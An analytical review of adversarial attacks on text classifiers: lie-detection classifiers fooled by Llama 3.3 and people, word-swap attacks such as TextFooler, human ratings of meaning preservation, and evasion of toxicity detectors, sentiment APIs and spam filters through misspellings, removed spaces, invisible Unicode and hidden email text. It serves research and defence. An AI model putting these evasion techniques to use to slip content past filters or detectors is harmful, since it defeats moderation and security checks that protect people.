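Lie-detection classifiers allow a cleaner test, because whether someone made up a story doesn't depend on how they word it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues attacked such a classifier, a recent successor to BERT with 78% accuracy, in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026). People and the language model Llama 3.3 each tried to make invented stories look true and true stories look invented. They had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's confidence after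 each one.

The researchers also had Llama paraphrase the stories once without mentioning deception. These are the shares of stories for which the label changed:

| Goal | People, up to 10 attempts | Llama, up to 10 attempts | Llama, first attempt | Llama, plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% | 53.8% | 35.4% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

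To check the meaning, 349 other people rated how well the rewrites and the originals followed from short summaries of the original stories. Llama's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals. The human rewrites were rated lower, so the researchers excluded the 70 with the lowest ratings, about a quarter, before calculating these results. The ratings therefore give no obvious reason to lower the 90.6% figure, though comparing a text with a three-sentence summary can't reveal every lost detail. In one published example, Llama left out what time the writer picked up a niece and added a phrase about "lasting memories".

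The plain paraphrases show how much of the attack's success comes from rewording alone. On the first attempt, trying to fool the classifier raised the success rate by 18 points, but the classifier accepted more than a third of the invented stories as true after an ordinary paraphrase. Someone who asked a language model to tidy up a false statement could fool this classifier by accident.

Llama almost always failed in the other direction, which suggests that it wasn't adapting its style to the goal. Whichever label it was aiming for, its rewrites used fewer words about thinking and more complex sentences, a style the classifier associated with truth. People, by contrast, changed their wording in opposite directions for the two goals. Averaging the success rates for the two directions would have hidden Llama's bias. Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier and one attacking model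 in the main experiment, so another pair might show a different bias.

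## Do the edits really keep the meaning?

Most word swaps that fool a classifier don't change the label a reader would give, but many change what the text says. The attacks therefore look much better in studies that test only the label than in studies that also test the meaning.

### One attack, two surveys

Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 MR sentences that TextFooler had edited to fool an older type of network. The judges' labels for the original and edited sentences agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated the sentences' meanings as "similar" (1 point), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0), and the average was 0.91.

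Morris and colleagues objected to this kind of question because two sentences that share most of their words look similar, even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning. They instead highlighted the differences and asked ten online workers per text how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, just above "not sure", and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues consider 4 ("agree") the minimum for a valid edit. The workers often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

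The two surveys conflict only about whether the edits keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues didn't ask which label fit the edited texts, so the 92% figure for labels could be right even if the 0.91 figure for meaning is too high.

### Four ways an edit can fail

Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an attack may have to meet. The edited text should keep its meaning, introduce no grammar errors, overlap with the original at the character level, and not make a reader suspect that someone altered it. They illustrate each constraint with a version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it, and they found real violations of three of the constraints in film reviews that TextFooler had edited.

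| Constraint | Broken line of Shakespeare | TextFooler's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "…to a winter's day?" | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" → "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee…" | "A grating, emaciated flick" → "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" | not tested |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee…" | "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" |

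LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people almost never make, such as "want to knew", a type that occurred twice in the original texts and 123 times in the edited ones.

Workers who saw a shuffled mix of original and edited MR sentences identified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They marked 57% of the edited sentences as computer-altered, but also 19% of the originals.

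### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints until people agreed that the edits preserved meaning. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally keep a sentence's meaning, then set the minimum cosine similarity between the two word vectors at 0.9. This allows an angle of about 26 degrees, while the released TextFooler program allows 60. Next, they tried five thresholds for sentence similarity and chose 0.98, using a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

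These are the results against BERT:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning kept, stricter attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| … without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| … without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
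| … without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold matters most. Without it, the attack regains more than half of its lost success on MR and all of it on IMDB, so TextFooler depends heavily on swapping words that people don't consider interchangeable. The grammar check makes almost no difference once the two similarity thresholds are in place.

Under the same strict constraints, the genetic algorithm's more thorough search did only slightly better than TextFooler's ranking, and the judges rated the two sets of edits almost equally on how well they kept the meaning.

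In a random sample of ten MR sentences, TextFooler succeeded on nine and the stricter attack on one. The new thresholds ruled out edits such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But some of the remaining attacks clearly keep the meaning. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched the classifier's label from negative to positive.

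Hauser and colleagues argue that the new thresholds are too strict, because people also accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores. The 10.6% may therefore underestimate how often a swap that keeps the meaning can fool BERT.

### Rating one swap at a time

But Hauser and colleagues' own estimate is even lower. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed workers each swap in a short extract, and asked whether it preserved the extract's meaning. The share of swaps scoring at least "somewhat agree" was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

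They count an attack as valid only if every swap in the text is good:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of good swaps. For TextFooler, v = 0.24, so an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 6%, and one with three 1.4%. Summing over all numbers of swaps gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, hence the claim that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve meaning.

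The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, more attacks are valid than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where each text contains only good swaps or only bad ones, TextFooler's figure could be about 24%. The test is also strict for long texts, since one poor swap out of ten can invalidate an attack even if a reader would hardly notice a change in the overall message.

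### What similarity scores measure

Most attack papers measure how well an edit keeps the meaning with a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Its similarity scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. An attack is a harder test for the encoder, because it searches through many candidate edits and may end up with those whose similarity the encoder overrates.

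The version of BAE that Hauser and colleagues tested requires a USE score of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. Yet workers rated BAE's swaps lower, at an average of 1.85 out of 7 compared with 2.55 for BERT-Attack's. Both attacks take replacement words from a language model, and a word can fit the sentence well but mean something else. Still, across all 400 swaps, people were more likely to accept those with higher USE scores.

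The USE similarity score partly reflects the number of edits. In Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in USE similarity. They concluded that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But this also means the USE score adds little to a count of changed words, which doesn't distinguish a harmless swap ("film" to "films") from a harmful one ("riveting" to "baffling").

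Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Singh and colleagues report a USE similarity of 0.84 for their genetic attack on BERT with the MR dataset, where it changed 20.7% of the words. Jin and colleagues report 0.65 for TextFooler, which changed 16.7%. Changing fewer words should usually give a higher similarity, so the two papers probably calculate or average the scores differently.

### Can people write better edits?

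People might choose better substitutes than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its confidence. They succeeded 86% of the time when they could make any swap, but only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

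Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the workers' successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Combined with how often each fooled the classifier, these rates mean that the workers fooled it and kept the sentiment on about 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler on about 92%. In most comparisons, the human edits looked no more or less natural than the programs'.

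The workers needed an average of only 11 queries per successful attack that kept the sentiment, not counting the queries that identified the important words. TextFooler needed 515. The result is therefore weak evidence that good edits are rare, because people can't try hundreds of versions of each review.

One of the reviews called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. TextFooler reversed the meaning of the phrase by changing "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier labelled the review positive. Readers still gave the edited review the most negative rating possible, presumably because of what the rest of it said. They also found it nearly as natural as the original (4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5).

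### Same label, same meaning, or unnoticed?

That example meets two standards and fails a third. The standards are that readers give the edited text the same label, that they find it has the same meaning, and that they don't notice the edit. Meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured all three. They showed 378 people film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some edited by one of nine word-swap attacks. Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. The meaning scores in the table run from 1 ("no", the edit doesn't preserve the meaning) to 4 ("yes").

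| Attack | Correct label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

Readers gave text edited by TextFooler the correct label almost as often as unedited text, but they found the edited text suspicious. BAE's edits looked more natural, but readers labeled the results correctly only slightly more often than chance.

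These figures don't describe typical attacks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose equal numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts. The attacks could change up to 40% of the words, except for the genetic attack, which could change only 20%. This lower limit probably helps the genetic attack in the comparison.

The study also casts doubt on automatic grammar checks. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the edited texts, while people who compared them with the originals saw new errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but their figures may show the opposite. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules. If the "yes" and "no" in their results answer that question, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered correct.

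### How suspicious are readers?

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras had people rate MR sentences on a scale, which separates slight doubt from near certainty in a way a yes-or-no question can't. They collected 3,715 ratings, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original sentences averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42. BAE's edits were rated the most suspicious, at 2.68, followed by deliberate misspellings at 2.55. TextFooler's edits averaged 2.24, and their difference from the originals narrowly missed statistical significance.

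Readers gave a score of 4 or 5 to only 21% of TextFooler's sentences, compared with 17% of the originals. By this measure, TextFooler's edits are much harder to notice than the earlier studies found. Part of the difference may be because Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about grammar and clarity just before asking whether a computer had altered the text, which may have put readers on their guard. Readers also often disagree. Of 315 sentences rated by three people each, only 43 received the same score from all three.

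Similarity scores don't predict suspicion. Tonni and colleagues compared 11 automatic measures of similarity with the human ratings, and the strongest correlation was −0.14. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore needs a separate test for suspicion. The researchers trained a model to predict it, with moderate success (a correlation of 0.52), and added the model to TextFooler as a constraint. For 18 of 23 sentences, most readers found the new version more human than TextFooler's usual output. The researchers had picked sentences for which TextFooler's usual edit looked especially suspicious, so the average improvement would probably be smaller.

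### What the success rate means

TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR varies severalfold depending on the standard for whether an edit keeps the meaning. The table applies the results of the human evaluations to the original success rate of 86.6%. It is only a rough guide, because the studies used different target models and samples of text.

| What counts as success | Share of successful edits that pass | Success rate |
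|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label changes | all | 87% |
| … and readers keep the original label | 86% to 92% | 74% to 80% |
| … and readers don't suspect alteration | 38% to 43% | 33% to 37% |
| The attack uses Morris and colleagues' stricter constraints | not applicable | 11% |

Even a perfectly natural edit would score only about 70% on the suspicion test, because readers also suspect about a fifth of unedited texts. The 11% comes from a new search, so it isn't the share of TextFooler's own edits that keep the text's meaning.

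Someone testing a classifier needs only the first human standard to establish a mistake. If an edited review is still negative but the classifier labels it positive, the classifier is wrong, however odd the wording. Hauser and colleagues reply that such attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. An error on "surprisingly sappy motorbike" is real, but it is weak evidence about how the classifier handles reviews that people actually write.

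Real attackers don't always need their edits to go unnoticed. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Yangyi Chen and co-authors that someone trying to get an insult past a filter can make obvious edits, as long as the insult still gets across. The same goes for a spammer whose customers can still work out what is for sale. In an example from Morris and colleagues, people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file to avoid detection and don't care.

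A phishing email is different, because awkward wording may warn the victim. A fake review also has to look genuine. Even for a spammer, keeping the label may not be enough. If an edit turns an advert for pills into one for watches, the message is still spam, but it is useless to someone who sells pills. Attackers need to preserve the part of the meaning that serves their purpose, and a general similarity score doesn't measure that.

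### Have attack papers become stricter?

The TextAttack library's developers urge users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of adversarial examples. Their *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends choosing thresholds based on human ratings. Papers from 2026 follow this advice unevenly.

*LBA* is one of the more careful papers. It includes USE similarity, grammar and fluency in the search, then uses a language model to assess how well the edited texts preserve meaning and how easy they are to understand. This is a fuller check than a USE score alone, but a language model's judgements of meaning also need checking against human ratings.

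Liang and colleagues also surveyed people about PivotAttack, but to measure how easy the method is to understand, not how well it preserves meaning. Ten computer science students tried to guess which words the attack would rank as most important. Singh and colleagues placed no limit on similarity during the search and measured it with USE afterwards. They recommend their attack when finding weaknesses matters more than keeping the text faithful.

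*RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, includes Morris and colleagues' stricter attack in its tests as well as the usual TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. It describes the stricter attack as TextFooler with extra fluency and grammar constraints, but the similarity thresholds account for nearly all of the difference in success between the two attacks.

*RL-ATTACK* (November 2026) still used USE similarity and the share of words changed to measure how well an attack on a sentence-pair classifier preserves meaning, so that its results could be compared fairly with earlier work. That is sensible for ranking attacks, but it also gives each new paper a reason to keep using measures that human ratings have called into question.

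## How are hate speech detectors and email filters evaded in practice?

In 2026, Microsoft and the security company Barracuda described evasive emails whose senders had put invisible characters inside words that could give the message away, or had surrounded the message with hidden harmless text. These emails contained no carefully chosen synonyms. Researchers have also fooled hate speech detectors with typing errors and missing spaces. Most of these edits need little or no search. They change the tokens that the model receives, while a reader sees almost the same text.

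### What the model receives

The damage an edit does depends on how the model divides up text. A word-based model has a fixed dictionary and replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" token. A character-based model counts short sequences of letters, such as "stu", "tup", "upi" and "pid" in "stupid". Here is what each edit does to a mild insult:

| Edit | What a reader sees | Tokens in a word-based model | Three-letter sequences of "stupid" that survive |
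|---|---|---|---|
| None | You are stupid | you, are, stupid | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped letters | You are stuipd | you, are, (unknown) | 1 of 4 |
| Added space | You are stu pid | you, are, (unknown), (unknown) | 2 of 4 |
| Removed spaces | Youarestupid | (unknown) | 4 of 4 |
| Cyrillic letter in place of "i" | You are stupid | you, are, (unknown) | 2 of 4 |
| Invisible character after "stu" | You are stupid | you, are, (unknown) | 2 of 4 |
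| Added harmless word | You are stupid love | you, are, stupid, love | 4 of 4 |

BERT and most newer models fall between these two types, because they divide an unfamiliar word into pieces. "Stuipd" might become "stu", "ip" and "d". The pieces keep some of the spelling, but the combination is rare in training data, so it may carry little of the insult's meaning.

Misspelling a word easily produces a string that isn't in the dictionary, because only a tiny fraction of the 26⁶ (about 309 million) possible six-letter strings are words. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing letters with look-alikes sharply reduced the performance of neural networks on several tasks but affected people mildly or not at all.

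Adding a harmless word leaves the insult intact but gives the model evidence for the harmless label. The 2005 good word attack used the same method against spam filters.

### Nine phrases on Perspective's website

Google and its unit Jigsaw developed Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. They define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from the service's demonstration website and edited them by hand, misspelling the offensive words or putting dots or spaces between the letters. On 24 February 2017, the original phrases scored 79% to 91% for toxicity, and the edited ones scored 2% to 20%.

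The researchers could see the score after every attempt, and they kept the edits that worked. Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings, but an edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others too. An attacker could therefore build a list of successful misspellings and reuse it without further queries.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the test with the same edits and found much higher scores, which suggests that Google had updated the model. They then tried an attack of their own: remove all the spaces and add the word "love". These are the toxicity scores for four of the nine phrases:

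| Phrase | Edit in 2017 | 2017 score, before → after | 2018 score, before → after the same edit | 2018 score, no spaces plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … If you think differently you're an idiot | idiiot | 84% → 20% | 95% → 94% | 35% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer … | st.upid | 86% → 2% | 92% → 38% | 37% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | st.upid, ig.norant | 91% → 11% | 97% → 53% | 37% |
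| It's stupid and wrong | stuipd | 89% → 17% | 88% → 82% | 35% |

Across all nine phrases, the average toxicity score with the old edits was 14% in 2017 and 72% in 2018. The new attack lowered every phrase's score to below 40%, the threshold under which Perspective labeled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

Eight of the nine phrases scored either 35% or 37% after the new attack, although they differ in length and content. Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%. The joined-up string probably gave the model almost no information, so it returned a score close to its default. The word "love" may have contributed little to the scores, but Gröndahl and colleagues didn't test Perspective on joined-up phrases without it.

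### Removing spaces across seven detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues also attacked seven hate speech detectors that they rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two were character-based models trained on Wikipedia comments, and five were word-based models trained on tweets. The researchers edited only the hateful texts in each test set, in six ways:

- They swapped two letters near the middle of a word, or replaced letters with similar-looking digits.
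- They put a space inside each content word, or removed all the spaces.
- They added between 10 and 50 random words, either common English words or words frequent in the non-hateful training texts.

None of these edits used feedback from the detector. The results are F1 scores for the hateful class, which combine the share of hateful texts that the detector finds with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the detector finds no hateful text.

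| Detector | Unedited | Swapped letters | Digits | Space added | Spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, simple | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character-based, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Word-based, LSTM network | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-based, mixed network | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

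Suppose a detector finds 75 of 100 hateful texts and raises 25 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. The attack doesn't change harmless texts, so the false alarms stay at 25, and a fall to 0.54 means the detector now finds only about 46 of the hateful texts.

Removing the spaces defeated every word-based detector because each text became a single unknown token. The detector's answer then depended only on the label it had learned to associate with that token. In another experiment in the same study, one word-based detector seemed unusually good at recognising that offensive tweets weren't hateful. This was because over 40% of the words in those tweets were outside its dictionary, and it had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text.

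The unknown token may not be enough to make such a detector choose the harmless label, so adding "love" pushes it further that way. With both edits, the five word-based detectors scored 0.00 or 0.01, and the two character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55. The character-based detectors keep most letter sequences inside the words but lose those that mark where a word begins or ends.

Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that character-based models resist attacks better. How these models process text makes this convincing for added and removed spaces, but the overall comparison is less reliable because the models were tested on different texts. The character-based detectors classified Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, while the word-based ones classified tweets averaging 20. Adding 30 words changes the mix of words in a tweet far more than in a long comment. The study also had no human readers,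 so it didn't measure how easily people can read a post without spaces.

The zeros also come from an older generation of models. A model that splits words into pieces doesn't reduce a whole post to one unknown token, so it should keep more information when spaces are removed. Adding harmless words is a more general problem. A post that contains a threat is still threatening after someone adds a recipe, but a classifier weighs the evidence across the whole text. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as deciding by "prevalence" when the task calls for "presence", and suggest looking for hateful passages instead of classifying the post as a whole.

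### When "not" causes a false alarm

Hosseini and colleagues also found the opposite error: Perspective gave harmless phrases high toxicity scores, which could get a harmless comment blocked. When they inserted "not" into the nine phrases, as in "they are not stupid", the scores were still 65% to 84%. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) call this a negation attack and tested it on a larger scale in *Not-in-Perspective*. It isn't an evasion attack in the sense used here, because "not" changes the meaning and therefore the correct label.

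Alexiou and Mertoguno took toxic comments from two public test sets and inserted "not" before the most toxic words. This produced 382 comments from one set and 418 from the other. They counted a comment as correctly classified if its toxicity score was below 0.5. Perspective classified only about one comment in each set correctly, an accuracy of 0.003.

Their most successful repairs leave Perspective unchanged and recalculate its score:

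1. Split the comment into segments that "not" affects and segments that it doesn't.
2. Ask Perspective for the toxicity score of each segment.
3. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, replace its score t with 1 − t.
4. Average the scores, weighting each segment by its share of the words.

For example, Perspective scores a comment about climate change that ends "you are not an idiot" at 0.80. The segment "not an idiot" scores 0.932 on its own, so the repair changes that score to 0.068. The other segments score 0.12 or less, and the final score is 0.107. This version of the repair classified 82% of the comments in one test set and 87% in the other as non-toxic. A variant that estimates the weights from further queries reached 84% and 86%.

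These results probably overstate the benefit. Every comment in the two test sets counted as non-toxic, so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 100%. The procedure negated only the words that most influenced Perspective's score, so some comments remained abusive and a high toxicity score for them was correct.

Much of the improvement may come from the averaging, not the logic. In the climate example, averaging the segment scores without reversing any of them already lowers the total from 0.80 to 0.198. That creates a new way to evade the detector. Take "It is not raining. You are an idiot." Suppose "It is" and "not raining" each score 0.03 and the insult scores 0.95. The insult makes up half of the words, so the formula gives

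0.25 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.49

and the comment passes as non-toxic. A longer remark about the weather would lower the score further. A fair test of the repair would need ordinary toxic comments with harmless negations in them.

The results may also describe an older version of Perspective, because the paper appeared in 2026 but lists April 2022 as the last access date for some of its web sources. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a new set of adversarial examples and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language after a 2022 update to the service.

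Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 but stopped taking new usage requests after February, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. OODA Loop reports that Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day by 2021, so many websites may need a replacement. The published attacks on Perspective won't necessarily work on a replacement, and nobody will be able to rerun them on Perspective after it closes.

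### TextBugger and commercial services

Hosseini and colleagues chose their misspellings by hand. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, automated the search and tried it on ten sentiment analysis services and models. Their attack first submits each sentence separately to find those that most strongly support the original label. It ranks the words in those sentences by deletion, much as TextFooler does, then tries five edits on each important word: 

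| Edit | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two letters | fooilsh |
| Use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Use a word with a similar embedding | silly |

It keeps the edit that lowers the original label's score the most and moves on to the next word. The attack gives up if a sentence encoder scores the edited text's similarity to the original below 0.8. These are the results on IMDB film reviews for four large providers:

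| Service | Accuracy before | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% |

Editing only two or three words of an average IMDB review changed the answer from Amazon's service. In one review, the attack put a space in "weak" and look-alike characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible", and Amazon's answer went from 100% negative to 89% positive.

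Success depended heavily on which words were edited. When Li, Ji and colleagues edited a random 10% of words in tests on their own models, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Their attack also needs the model's confidence scores, which many spammers and forum users never see. People labelled 94.9% of the edited texts correctly, though they may still have noticed the odd spelling.

The companies replied that they would fix the errors in their next versions, so the 2018 figures are weak evidence about today's services. But commercial classifiers remain vulnerable to other edits. In 2026, the synonym-based *SEP-Attack* fooled Google Cloud on most test reviews.

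### Characters that nobody can see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows edits that readers can't see, unlike spelling errors. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists invisible characters, look-alike letters and two other kinds of edit. A backspace character can hide the character before it, and a right-to-left control character reverses the display order, so the stored letters "diputs" appear as "stupid".

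Boucher and co-authors combined all four in an attack called *Bad Characters*. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the attack against fact-checking systems, explains that a model's vocabulary usually lacks these characters, so the model receives unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces. The attack uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best places to put them, under a limit on the total number of changes. In the fact-checking tests, it often hid the names and main verbs that a claim depended on.

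Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers formalized the technique as an attack on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from late 2018 in which attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's email protection for Office 365, and succeeded. The paper identifies 24 such characters that could interfere with a text classifier.

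An attack that succeeds in a laboratory works in practice only if the characters reach the recipient. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* by sending ten text messages for each type of edit to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its successor RCS. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones. The right-to-left trick failed because the messaging app corrupted the control character as the sender wrote the message. The result may not apply to email, where the sender controls the message's code more directly.

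### An invisible character in "funding"

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign that used invisible characters on a very large scale. The company's researchers found it with a rule they had written to detect a different attack, in which attackers hide instructions to an AI assistant that reads someone's email. Those instructions can be written in Unicode "tag" characters, an invisible copy of the ordinary alphabet. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

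The messages offered business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. Their senders had placed a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A filter that looks for the exact string "funding" won't match the altered word. A model that divides words into pieces may receive "fun", a strange character and "ding", none of which suggests a loan. The trick has no effect on a filter that first removes invisible characters.

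The campaign used this method for about three months. It ran on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends, reached 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the matching messages came from senders with names made from a small set of financial words, such as "guardiangrowthfunding". The senders relayed most of these messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, which made it harder for filters to judge the mail by its source.

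Microsoft says that protections that didn't depend on the tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the sending address, flagged over 99% of the messages. Its filters can also take a picture of a message and read the visible text in the picture. If the 99% figure holds for the busiest day, these protections missed fewer than 24,000 of that day's messages. The detection rule for tag characters may have caught some of those.

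Inserting tag characters can even make a message easier to catch, because ordinary email rarely contains them. The first version of Microsoft's detection rule raised false alarms over the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches before February came from the systems of security companies and mail providers, or from researchers testing the technique.

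The figures don't measure how much the invisible characters helped the senders, because Microsoft would have to compare the same messages with and without them. ActiveCampaign ran such a comparison on its own moderation system and reported the same verdicts for both versions. But that system had let the campaign's mail out, so it may have accepted both. The broader campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them, so the senders didn't depend on them.

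### Hidden stories in phishing emails

Email also lets a sender hide whole paragraphs, because the message can contain instructions for how to display its text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes phishing emails that promised expiring reward points and gift cards. The senders surrounded the visible offer with hidden stories, small talk and project notes, which contained words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". Security companies call this text salting, and it is a form of good word attack in which the added words are hidden from the recipient.

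The senders hid the text in several ways at once, so that it would stay hidden if one method failed. They cropped the visible area to nothing, set the line height to zero, and shifted text almost 10,000 pixels off the left edge of the screen. They could also break up a phrase by inserting random text with a font size of zero. The code might contain "Your pass", some random text and "word expired", while the recipient sees only "Your password expired".

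A filter that reads an email's code without working out which text is visible receives the lure and the hidden filler together. In Barracuda's example, a 20-word lure sits inside a 400-word story and makes up less than 5% of the text. Language models used as filters can also take the hidden text into account unless their developers train or instruct them to ignore it. Attackers can use language models to write different filler for every email, which makes the emails harder to recognise by their wording.

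Hidden text can be a warning sign. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, using over a year of data from March 2024 onwards, found hidden text far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate email. But ordinary senders also use the display instructions that hide text for design, so a filter can't block every message that contains them.

### What a security company's count shows

Barracuda reports that it detected more than one million of these attacks between April and July 2026. The count establishes that criminals use the method, and gives a minimum for how often they used it against Barracuda's customers. It doesn't give a success rate, because

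number detected = number sent to customers × share detected

Barracuda's count of one million detected attacks would be the same whether its filters missed about 1,000 attacks (a 99.9% detection rate) or 250,000 (an 80% rate). An attack that evaded the filters every time would not be counted at all.

Such a number is easy to misread. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, contains an AI-generated summary of Barracuda's findings. Its headline describes the million emails Barracuda detected as having got through, which Barracuda never reported.

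The count can also rise because attackers send more, because the company gains customers, or because it writes a better detection rule. Microsoft's daily figures are more informative because Microsoft applied one rule to the days before and after 9 February. The overnight jump of about 60 times almost certainly reflects a change in what the attackers sent. Both companies sell email protection, and their reports recommend the kind of product they offer, so independent tests would be useful, but this is no reason to doubt that the campaigns took place.

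Researchers can measure the share of spam that a filter misses by sending the messages themselves, because they then know how much spam was sent. Salman and colleagues sent spam and legitimate texts from a newly registered phone number to three messaging apps with spam filters, and submitted texts to three online spam detection services. Even without evasive edits, the apps missed 8.0%, 23.7% and 27.4% of the spam. Two of the online services missed 68.8% and 85.4%. The third missed 16.6% but flagged 65.0% of the legitimate messages. The online services were designed for email or general text, which may explain part of their poor results.

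All the systems were also vulnerable to edited spam. The visible edits changed at most one character in each common spam word and left links and phone numbers unchanged so that the message would still be useful to the spammer. The messages came from a new phone number, so the filters had no sender history to use. The test therefore measures how well the filters judge text alone, whereas the protections that caught most of the emails in Microsoft's report relied heavily on other information.

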